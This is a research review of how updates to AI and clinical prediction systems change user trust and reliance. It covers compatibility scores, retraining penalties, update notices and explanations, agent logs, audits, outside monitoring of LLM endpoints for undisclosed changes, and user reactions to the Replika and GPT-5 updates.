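The doctor accepts the predictions for elderly patients and works out the others herself. If her own work is faultless, she made no errors before the update and now makes 20. She also spends time checking 900 predictions that are all correct. A colleague who accepted every prediction would go from 50 errors to 20, and would correctly consider the new version a great improvement.

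The score would also have been 0.979 if the 20 new errors had been spread evenly over the patients the old model got right, because it counts new errors regardless of which patients they involve. About two of the errors would then have involved elderly patients, and the doctor would hardly have been affected. Calculating the score only for the patients for whom she relies on the model gives 80/100, or 0.80, which is much closer to her experience.

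The compatibility score can also mislead anyone reading a developer's report. A score of 97.9% is the lowest possible for these two accuracies, although it sounds excellent. A model with only 20 errors can get at most 20 of the 950 cases wrong, so the score must lie between 97.9% and 100%. When models are accurate, the score stays close to 100% even if every error is new. A hospital would learn more from the number of new errors and a list of the patients they affect.

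Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user if the new model is still right on every case where that user trusts the system and the old model was right. They call it *globally compatible* if the new model is right on every case the old one got right. A globally compatible update is safe for all users, whatever they have learned about when to trust the system. Local compatibility is a weaker requirement, but the developer has to know which cases each user trusts the system on, which is difficult to establish even for one user and infeasible for thousands.

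### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Developers train a model by minimising a *loss*, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues use the logarithmic loss L, which for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It depends only on the new model, so ordinary training has no reason to preserve what the old one did well. They add a term that they call *dissonance*:

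L_c = L + λ · D

D equals L on the cases that the old model got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ. This multiplies the loss by 1 + λ wherever the old model was right. At λ = 1, an error on such a case adds twice as much to the loss as it otherwise would, so the new model will tend to make its remaining mistakes where the old one already made them.

A simpler method penalises the new model whenever its probabilities differ from the old model's. Bansal and colleagues point out that this teaches it the old model's mistakes too. They also tried a version that rewards imitation only where the old model was right.

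To find out whether ordinary updates need this treatment, the researchers trained pairs of models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default or a patient would die in hospital. The old model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. The new models were always better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the new model got 60% of the old model's correct cases wrong. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for commercial systems, because a model trained on 200 examples is weak and gets many cases right by luck. More encouragingly, raising the penalty λ from zero at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, and larger losses came only at high compatibility.

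So a developer can often reduce the disruption with little extra work if it keeps the old model and has a set of cases with known answers. But the penalty has the same limitation as the score. It counts a new error on an elderly patient the same as any other, so a developer who wanted to protect the doctor would have to give her patients extra weight. The penalty also doesn't help with changes outside the model. If an engineer raises the threshold for the kidney alert, the model isn't retrained, so there is no loss to add a penalty to.

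### Explanations that change while the advice stays the same

An update can change the reasons a system gives for its advice without changing the advice itself. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how this affects trust. Their participants, again from Mechanical Turk, judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or, in other experiments, whether borrowers would default. In the mushroom task, participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction and the two features that had contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer. They judged fifteen mushrooms before the update and fifteen after.

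Wang and Yin told all participants that the model was being updated and had them wait ten seconds for it to finish, so the change was not silent. Their design is valuable because it isolates one element of an update. Every group saw the same predictions for the same mushrooms, and only the highlighted features differed. On average, the new explanations shared 100%, 60% or 10% of their features with those the old model would have given, depending on the group.

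People noticed that the explanations had changed, whereas those in the photo search were guessing almost blindly. Being told about an update must have helped, and a changed reason on a familiar kind of case is easier to see than a changed error rate. Yet Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the change affected how often people's final answers agreed with the model's. It did affect the trust people reported in the experiments on loans, a subject they had their own views on. They trusted the model more when its new reasons fitted better with what they already believed about borrowers, and less when the reasons fitted worse.

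Since the predictions were the same for everyone, the quality of the advice cannot explain those differences in trust. Familiar-sounding explanations can apparently increase trust in an update. Relying on familiarity isn't always a mistake, because a loan model that ignores income might well fail on cases outside the experiment. But participants had no feedback on accuracy, so they couldn't check whether their trust was justified.

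The result is also a clear example of trust and reliance changing separately. This may be partly because of how Wang and Yin measured reliance. They counted every final answer that matched the model's prediction, including those where the person had chosen the same answer before seeing it. Those answers would match regardless of the person's opinion of the model, so including them dilutes any effect on the other answers.

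### Trust that survives a harmful update

No direct replication of the photo-matching experiment or the 2019 game seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), concerns updates that may make a system worse. Its 280 participants coached a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds they corrected the agent's moves, and the software then proposed a replacement agent that matched their corrections more closely. Most participants watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The experimenters had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

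Some of the updates made the agent worse. In these cases, people who watched both agents on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time. Others watched the agents on a board selected because their scores differed most there, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attributed the first group's poor result to an assumption that feedback always helps.

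The demonstration may also have misled people. A new agent can play better on the board its coach has just corrected but worse on the others, so a participant who saw only that board would have had good reason to keep the new agent. It was also reasonable to expect an update to help. In a comparison group that received every update automatically, 65% of the updates improved the agent across all the boards. Because that group had no choice, the experiment cannot show how often people accept a harmful update when they are only notified of it and see no demonstration, which is the usual situation outside the laboratory.

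At the end, each participant chose whether to play a final round for a cash bonus or let the agent play it. Among those who had seen the most revealing boards, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. In the other groups, participants' willingness to rely on the agent was unrelated to how good it was, even though they had trained it themselves.

People may also be slow to revise their opinions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated its future accuracy from 0 to 100. In 67.3% of trials the estimate did not change. When it did, it changed by about as much as it should have according to a statistical benchmark.

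The AI in this experiment never changed, so the finding is only indirect evidence about updates. It is also less alarming than it looks. Suppose someone expects 70% accuracy and is as confident as if she had already seen ten outputs. One more success should raise her estimate to 72.7%, but if she answers in round numbers, she will still say 70%. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged answer does not prove an unchanged belief. If beliefs really are this slow to change, though, an operator could keep trusting a gradually worsening system for a long time.

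### From paid tasks to real work

All of these people did short tasks, most of them for a few dollars or less, and some of the kinds of mistakes they made would carry over to a hospital more than others.

People probably miss real changes more often in ordinary work than in the photo search. Mohanty and colleagues prompted their participants to consider a change by asking after every trial whether the model had changed, and nobody asks nurses that question. Experience could make nurses better or worse at noticing changes. After a year with the kidney alert, a nurse knows much better what is normal than anyone can learn from eight portraits, but she also has more reason to attribute one odd result to chance. Participants in the photo search did not get better at the judgement as they went along, although seven comparisons are too few to show whether experience helps.

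People may suspect a change that never happened less often on the ward than in the experiments, since much of the 62% false-alarm rate could come from participants feeling that the question called for an answer. Dismissing the problem would still be unwise, because none of the experiments that included an update used a language model. A language model can answer the same question differently on two consecutive days, which gives its users many more occasions for false suspicion than a face-matching program does.

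The experiments' low stakes matter most when interpreting participants' continued trust in a system that had become worse. An accepted error cost 16 cents in the 2019 game, and a participant who wrongly kept a bad agent lost at most part of a £1 bonus. Clinicians are accountable for their mistakes, so they might watch more closely. But they are also busier, and checking takes time that another patient needs, whereas the game's workers could get the right answer by pressing a button. The experiments don't show whether accountability or lack of time would have more effect on how closely clinicians check.

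These experiments also don't show whether failing to explain a change is harmful in itself, because none of the researchers explained a change to some participants and hid the same change from others. Bansal and colleagues compared different updates, Wang and Yin told all their participants about the updates, and Mohanty and colleagues told none of their 252 participants.

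## Experiments with notices, explanations and audits

If the developer of the kidney alert finally writes to the ward about the missed hip patients, the nurses might trust the alert more, as the developer probably hopes. Their trust might instead become better calibrated, falling for hip patients and staying the same for everyone else. Or they might make better decisions and catch kidney failures they would have missed. A message can have one of these effects without the others, but many experimenters measure only trust.

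### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of open country and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was reliable.

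Some students also learned that the aid might err because it looked for human-like shapes, which the shade of a tree can have. These students trusted and relied on the aid more. This helped those with a reliable aid, who would otherwise have rejected good advice. But the explanation also raised trust when the aid did not deserve it.

The explanation may have helped students to predict the errors, which would fit Lee and See's finding that people tolerate faults they know about. It may also have served as an excuse for the errors. In the trials that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, the gap between what people expected from an AI and its latest result predicted whether they changed their estimate of its accuracy. When an error occurs, this gap is smaller for someone who already expects errors.

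For this reason, an explanation that fits any mistake is dangerous. If the developer tells the nurses that the alert can fail on unusual patients, every missed patient will seem to confirm the explanation, and the nurses could go on trusting the alert however many patients it misses. With a more specific explanation, such as that the alert misses patients in the ten days after a hip operation, a miss in any other patient would be as surprising as before.

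### Telling people that the model has been updated

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested what a notice does after a system has failed. They recruited 300 people through Prolific. Half classified shapes and half classified animals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some items were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. Others were shapes the researchers had invented or little-known animals such as the markhor, a wild goat. Participants could easily tell whether the AI was right about the familiar items, but on the unfamiliar ones they judged it correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. Many operators can likewise check only part of a system's output and must take the rest on trust.

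The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or nothing. Each of these five groups had 30 people per task. After each block, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a 12-item questionnaire.

During the bad spell, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. The table shows each message's effect on final trust compared with no message, adjusted for people's earlier ratings. Pareek and colleagues report the figures for the update notice directly, and the others follow from their comparisons between messages.

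| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The standard error of each difference is about 0.18, so only the update notice clearly did better than silence (p = 0.001 in both tasks). Pareek and colleagues also call the apology effective and say that the denial backfired. The apology did better than the denial, but with groups of 30, neither differs reliably from silence.

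When the AI improved after its failure, trust recovered a little among people who had to discover the improvement for themselves. Seeing a notice raised trust further, by about as much as the failure had lowered it, so people who saw the notice ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start. Because the AI performed identically for every group, this comes close to the comparison of announced and unannounced improvements that experiments with silent updates lack.

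It is harder to say whether the extra trust was deserved. The AI was only as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and in between it had got eight answers out of ten wrong. People who believed the notice could reasonably blame those errors on an old version, but the notice gave no details of what had gone wrong or how anyone had tested the repair. One participant trusted the AI "almost completely again" after hearing about technical improvements.

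No group in the experiment saw the notice and then another run of bad advice, so it is unclear whether people believed the notice itself or believed it because the next answers were good. Some comments mention both the notice and the good answers. Unlike the other messages, the notice also came with a six-second wait while the model supposedly updated, which may have made it more convincing.

Pareek and colleagues compared the messages only by their effect on trust ratings, so the experiment does not show whether the notice improved anyone's decisions. They did find that the odds of participants accepting the AI's answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just been right about a familiar one. Judging the AI by its last answer is sensible if its errors come in runs, as they did here, but would mislead a nurse whose system is excellent on the simple cases she can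 check and poor on the others.

Trust is also easier to repair with a message after one failure than after several. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and that a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing after a simpler repair. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), Esterwood and Robert tested such messages over several failures and none fully restored trust, although the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover. If a developer announces an improved model every fortnight, each notice will probably do less to restore trust than the one before.

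*When Robots Say No* also describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot regained the most trust when it blamed its failure on outside circumstances and the least when it blamed its own lack of integrity. An organisation that only wants to regain trust therefore has a reason to blame something external, such as the hospital's data, whether or not it caused the failure. The nurses cannot check the claim without access to the records.

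### Letting people see the difference

A developer can show people what a change does instead of describing it. Solomon and colleagues compared a written notice with three kinds of demonstration among the 280 people who coached a ball-collecting agent. A group of 69 read a notice that the agent had been updated. The others watched the old and new agents play side by side: 62 on the board they had just corrected, 76 on a random board and 73 on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

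After five rounds of updates, the agents' average score was 9.77 in the group shown the most revealing boards, 9.02 in the group shown random boards and 8.11 in the group given only the notice. People in the notice group could not refuse an update, which must explain part of their poor result. People in both board groups could refuse, so the 0.75-point gap between those two groups comes from the choice of board (p = 0.037).

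People with the revealing boards also rated their agents higher, at 3.64 on a scale where 4 meant "as good as me", against 3.09 for people who had only read the notice. They were the most willing to let the agent play for money, though the difference was clear only against the group with random boards. Since their agents were better, trust, calibration and decisions all improved together here.

The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them. People who watched the board they had corrected were the most likely to say that the demonstration showed what their feedback had done, yet they were far worse at rejecting harmful updates than people who saw the most revealing boards. A developer who tests update notices by asking users whether they found them helpful could easily choose the wrong one.

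A hospital could borrow the idea by showing nurses the twenty recent patients on whom the old and new versions of the kidney alert disagreed most. The developer would have to keep the old version running for this. Somebody would also have to find out which version was right about each patient, whereas the experimenters had a scoring rule that settled which agent was better.

### When explanations sell wrong advice

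Explanations of individual answers have a mixed record. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) reviewed experiments in which an AI advised people and often explained its advice. In some, people trusted the advice more simply because it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was. This added trust improves decisions when the AI is much better than the person, but telling people to accept all of the AI's advice would also do that. When the AI is wrong, the added trust increases over-reliance.

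Their stricter test is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They propose that explanations achieve this only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says a maze has a way out, the user must trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. For example, an AI that judges whether a hotel review is fake may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake.

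Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments, and their theory fits the list almost perfectly.

| Does the explanation let people verify the answer? | Tasks | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | None in 21. In 3, people did better than either alone, but also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence |
| Yes | 5 | All 5 |

The theory may fit the results so well partly because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when they already knew how the experiments had turned out. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and other questions whose answers people can look up or work out, so the kind of task may matter as much as the explanation. Still, the theory explains why so many sensible-looking explanations failed and predicts which records should help operators.

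A small calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a missed kidney failure costs as much as 200 minutes of a nurse's time, and the system is wrong about 3% of patients. Accepting its output then costs an average of 6 minutes per patient (0.03 × 200). If checking one patient takes 10 minutes, the nurse should accept everything. If an explanation puts the relevant blood values side by side and cuts the check to 1 minute, she should check everybody. In general, checking is worth the time when

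p × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, L is the cost of missing it and c is the cost of a check. This assumes that a check always finds the error. Her trust in the system is the same in both cases, and her decisions improve because checking has become cheap.

A change record affects the other side of the inequality, because it can show the nurse that p has risen to, say, 20% for hip patients. Missed errors then waste an average of 40 minutes per patient, so even the slow check is worth doing for them. A useful notice therefore has to identify which cases to check, and the one that Pareek and colleagues tested did not.

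It can also be easier to verify one answer than its opposite. Fok and Weld point out that a valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but a faulty path does not prove that it has none. Similarly, a nurse can quickly confirm an alert that shows her the rise in creatinine, but when no alert appears, she has nothing to confirm.

Recent but much smaller evidence also suggests that explanations can raise trust without giving people grounds for it. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that scores, step by step, how trustworthy an AI system has been and how much its user trusts it. Explanations that only added context raised the user's trust on 7 of 10 steps. On the four of those steps where the user already trusted the system too much, the explanation narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness only once. When the system corrected the error, the gap narrowed on all six steps where the user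 trusted it too much. The counts are tiny, and the informative part of the result is the rise in users' trust, because the scoring rules never allowed added context to raise the system's trustworthiness score.

### Checking an agent's work from its log

AI agents make the cost of checking very concrete, because one task can leave a log of dozens of steps. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), researchers watched eight people deal with agents that had made mistakes. These people typically reread the log from beginning to end to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work. Six of the eight said that being able to take over the agent's screen still left them unsure when to check. One commented that if she had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." (The obvious alternative, checking only at the end, risks a long search and a lot of repeated work.)

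*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), from a project at Microsoft Research, reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. The existing display showed a long list of steps interspersed with summaries, and people using it missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better.

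Saving time without losing accuracy helps a busy operator. The extra confidence is less welcome, because nothing in the results justified it. Confidence in one's own verdict differs from trust in the agent, but it could have the same effect on a ward. A nurse who is surer that she has checked properly has less reason to ask a colleague.

Another study of logs had a better result. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared VibeTrace, a visual display of an AI coding agent's steps, with the plain log of an existing coding tool. The researchers took ten logs from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each, asking what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They report that people understood the logs and found errors and their causes more effectively and more quickly with VibeTrace.

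The two results may differ because people had different tasks. People asked a question such as "which step caused the error?" already know that there is an error and have a short list of places to look. In the Microsoft project, people first had to judge whether the agent's answer was right, as operators usually do. Once operators know that something is wrong, they need a log that helps them find the cause, so the VibeTrace result bears more on investigation than on everyday supervision. That result also comes from comparing two displays of the same log, so it doesn't show how much better either is than no log.

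People can also read a model's written reasoning, although it may not be accurate. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants judged whether answers were correct after reading either the raw text of the reasoning or one of two visual versions of it. They were right 17 times out of 18 with the raw text, and 16 and 17 times out of 18 with the visual versions. The questions were too easy to reveal a difference. Some participants became more doubtful when the reasoning showed hesitation and rechecking, but most others felt surer because they understood it better. One said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result", though a person can follow every step of an argument without noticing that it starts from the wrong number.

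Volunteers in these studies may also be unusually willing to check an AI's work, which would make logs more useful to them than to people who never open them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) recruited 16 Excel users aged 21 to 31 to compare a spreadsheet agent that shows its actions with one that only summarises them. Of these users, 69% said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors they would have caught themselves.

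In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue worked with an AI agent on a step of data analysis in their field, sending it 100 messages in total. Afterwards they said whether they had seen the agent's explanations, its code and the checks made by an AI reviewer, and how much each had increased their trust. That question gave them no obvious way to report that reading the code, for example, had made them trust the agent less. If O'Neill is right that a good record must be able to lower trust, researchers should ask about decreases in trust as well as increases.

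### Assurance from somebody else

Most nurses will never read a log. At best they will learn that someone else has read one, so it matters how people respond to another party's assurance.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census, about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased people's stated trust in the system and their willingness to use it for both minor and serious decisions, with a larger effect for serious ones. Interviewees said a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but it did less for worries about how well the system worked.

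This finding shows only that trust was higher. The people surveyed could not check whether a system deserved its label, so we cannot tell whether the label improved their calibration or decisions. The interviews suggest that people are aware of this limitation. A nurse mostly wants to know whether the alert will work for her patients, and she can learn little about that from a general label.

After an election, officials in most US states check a sample of paper ballots against the voting machines' totals. Voters cannot inspect the counting software and, much like the nurses, have to rely on someone else's check. In *Trust in the Count*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 2,000 Americans to consider audits that differed in who carried them out, how officials announced the results and how large a discrepancy the auditors found. Who did the audit and how officials announced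 the results affected people's confidence more than the size of the discrepancy.

People seemed to judge the audit by its form more than by its result, which is consistent with Michael Power's work on auditing. A more charitable interpretation is that they took an auditor's admission of a small discrepancy as evidence that the audit worked. Either way, an audit report that raises confidence does not prove that the count was right or that people understood what the auditors found.

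Voters are a poor stand-in for trained operators. Supporters of the losing side tend to trust the count less than supporters of the winner, whatever the quality of the software. Voters also see only one result every year or two, get no independent feedback on whether it was correct, and can do little with their opinion of it. A nurse sees the alert's output every day, eventually learns what happened to many of her patients, and can check a chart whenever she has doubts, so her own experience might easily outweigh an auditor's report. Party loyalty doesn't affect her trust in the alert, although her managers may have a stake in the system if they chose it and signed the contract.

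### An experiment with professional operators

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of an audit trail on professional operators. Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of the record's content from the effect of being told anything at all, and from the reassurance of knowing that an outsider has checked the record.

Researchers could test the effects of notices, explanations and audits on nurses using a simulated kidney alert whose threshold rises halfway through the experiment. One group would not be told about the change. Another would get a bare notice of an update, like the one Pareek and colleagues used. A third would see the change record, with the old and new thresholds and the tests behind the decision, and a fourth would see the same record after an independent engineer had confirmed it. In each group, half of the nurses would get a change that the developer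 had tested properly, and the other half would get one that nobody had tested on hip patients. The researchers would ask the nurses how much they trusted the alert for hip patients and, separately, for other patients. They would also record which charts the nurses opened and count the kidney failures they missed.

If the record works as its supporters hope, nurses who see the careless change will trust the alert less for hip patients, open those patients' charts and miss fewer failures. The study would need 240 nurses, 30 for each of the eight combinations, and each would have to take part for long enough to get used to the alert before it changed. That is expensive, which may be the main reason researchers have mostly studied students and online volunteers.

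## Field measurements and surveys of deployed systems

Customers who suspect that a commercial AI model has changed can usually examine only its answers, and they often can't run an earlier version for comparison. Researchers have found ways to detect a change from the answers alone. Others have studied how users and hospital staff fared when a system changed.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the first widely read measurement in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the paper's first version, GPT-4 correctly identified whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

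The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that every number in Chen and colleagues' test was prime. If a model switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime", its accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to near zero without any loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, but only from 84% to 51%.

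The programming test had a different flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Web pages use these marks to display code neatly, but a computer can't run a program that contains them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. GPT-4's programming had probably improved, although this is uncertain with only 50 problems.

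Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of ability, but either can hurt an operator. If a company's software ran the model's answers directly, the formatting marks around the code would have made most of them fail, though a programmer who copied code from the chat window would hardly have noticed the marks.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer's software normally reaches a model through an *endpoint*, a web address that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. The simplest way to monitor an endpoint is to send it the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that does this, using the same set of ordinary-language prompts for every endpoint. The hospital with the kidney alert could do something similar by running stored data from 50 past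 patients through the alert every Monday. After the engineer raised the threshold to 0.70, the patient with a score of 0.64 would no longer have triggered an alert, and the hospital would have noticed the change within a week.

Because a language model's wording varies at random, a monitor has to collect many answers from each of two periods and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to measurable features of the text and could tell five OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3 70B apart.

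Telling two models apart is easier than noticing that one model has changed slightly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates substitution, where a provider swaps one model for another, from drift within a model that keeps the same name. Methods for detecting substitution already work well, and one can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts. Drift matters to any customer who pays for a dated version believing that the date guarantees the same behaviour.

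The trick to finding small changes cheaply is to choose prompts on which the model is almost undecided. A language model gives each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, a score. If two tokens A and B are far ahead of the rest, it chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is A's lead over B and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that A and B are exactly tied and an update gives A a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's share of the answers rises from 50% to 50.25%. A monitor would need about 630,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. At a temperature of 0.01, A's share rises from 50% to 73%, and 66 answers from each period are enough.

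*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) calls such prompts *border inputs* and reports that they detect subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only the output. However, each endpoint has its own border inputs, and a change may break the old ties, so the monitor may have to search for new border inputs, whereas a fixed set of prompts gives one continuous history.

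Some providers also return the probability the model assigned to each token. A monitor can then measure small shifts in these probabilities instead of estimating them from thousands of answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares this method with two others. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

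| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat questions from a standard benchmark | 0.88 (0.80 to 0.94) | $332 |
| Compare samples of output text | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.73) | $146 |
| Track the probability of a single token | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.96) | $0.14 |

The intervals for the first and last methods overlap, so probability tracking may be no more accurate than repeating benchmark questions, but it is much cheaper. At these rates, watching 189 endpoints for a year would cost about $26 with probability tracking and almost $63,000 with benchmark questions. However, probability tracking works only where the provider chooses to return the probabilities.

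### Undisclosed changes are common

The study that introduced the probability method monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, whether or not the model's weights are public. Public weights offer limited protection because the company that runs the model for customers can still alter the software around it.

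The researchers had no list of true changes to check their results against, so they reported a change only if the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's own running average and also large in absolute terms. Hourly checks over four months produced more than 540,000 comparisons, so a test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would have given over 500 false alarms. A test this strict should miss many small changes. Some of the changes it detects may also be harmless, because a model's probabilities can shift without changing its answers in a way a customer would notice.

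The researchers had to write to the providers to learn what had changed. An outside monitor can establish roughly when behaviour changed, which would narrow a search through the developer's change records, but it can't replace those records. It can also miss changes that matter. A monitor attached only to the kidney model would have found nothing after the engineer raised the threshold, because the scores stayed the same. A provider that wanted to hide an update could also recognise prompts that arrive every hour and keep answering them with the old version.

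### What users wrote after two large updates

Some updates are obvious to users. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role play without telling users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which many users found colder. OpenAI had announced the launch in advance.

*Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues, compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Across 54,861 posts, the share with negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% in Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). A language model classified the posts. Two of the researchers checked 350 of them by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots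 emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

The size of the Replika effect is less certain than these figures suggest. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed 12,793 Replika posts from the same episode using different software. Its daily averages work out at about 25% negative before the update and 38% after it. The level after the update matches the figures above, but the rise is only half as large, perhaps because the two classifiers treat everyday complaints differently.

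The number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 a day to 374. Of the 281 extra posts a day, 118 were negative, enough to account for the whole rise in negativity even if the regular posters were as content as before. The share of negative posts is therefore a poor guide to the share of users who were upset. The update almost certainly caused the rise, though, because negativity did not increase in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

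It's harder to say what the users were reacting to. They had lost a feature that many had paid for, and posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. They had also lost something like a partner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but not to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss. This grief has little to do with an operator's trust, which depends on whether the system's output is accurate enough to act on.

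After the two updates, negativity about Replika was high on 29 of the next 30 days, while negativity about ChatGPT peaked at once and faded faster, although it remained above its earlier level. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of an announcement from the effects of differences in the products, users and losses. However, the ChatGPT figures show that a large backlash can follow an announced update.

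In a related experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made their companion cold or left it unchanged. Some also read that they could go back to the earlier version. This offer reduced mourning from 51 to 39 on the study's scale if the companion had turned cold, but raised it from 8 to 16 if nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. The participants only imagined the update, but a notice offering to restore the previous version could plausibly have the same effect on a ward.

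A few of the people who protested against GPT-5 were closer to being operators. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X from the campaign to bring GPT-4o back, and found that some came from people who had built the model into their professional work. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that these made up about 13% of the posts, while 27% expressed attachment to the model. Many users also objected to having no choice. About half of the posts with words such as "forced" demanded rights of some kind, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. All the posts came from 381 accounts over nine days, so they are weak evidence of how common any of these views were.

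Forum users also report changes that may never have happened. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found reports of personality drift within a supposedly stable version in 22% of the discussions about models. The monitoring results make these reports harder to dismiss, because providers do alter models without renaming them. But participants in the photo-search experiment often reported changes that had not happened. Without a change record, neither users nor researchers can tell which reports are right.

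Posts like these are good evidence that an update can upset people, and of the theories they form about it. For example, *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports that Replika users spoke of "post-update blues", which one user explained as the AI learning to handle new data. But forums contain only the changes that somebody noticed and cared enough to write about. Mohanty and colleagues cited the Replika backlash as a reason to expect people to be able to notice a new model, but found that their own participants were guessing.

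### Hospital models that drift

Hospitals eventually learn what happened to most of their patients, so researchers can measure whether a model's predictions have become worse, not just whether they have changed. Davis, Lasko and colleagues did this for a real equivalent of the kidney alert in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017). They built seven models from records of 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012.

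The models continued to rank patients by their risk of kidney injury about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself, even though nobody had altered them. The older statistical methods overestimated it more than the machine-learning ones. The growing error was closely linked to changes over the years in how common kidney injury was. On a ward with a fixed alert threshold, overestimated risks would produce more and more false alarms. The test used stored records, however, so no nurses had to respond to such alarms.

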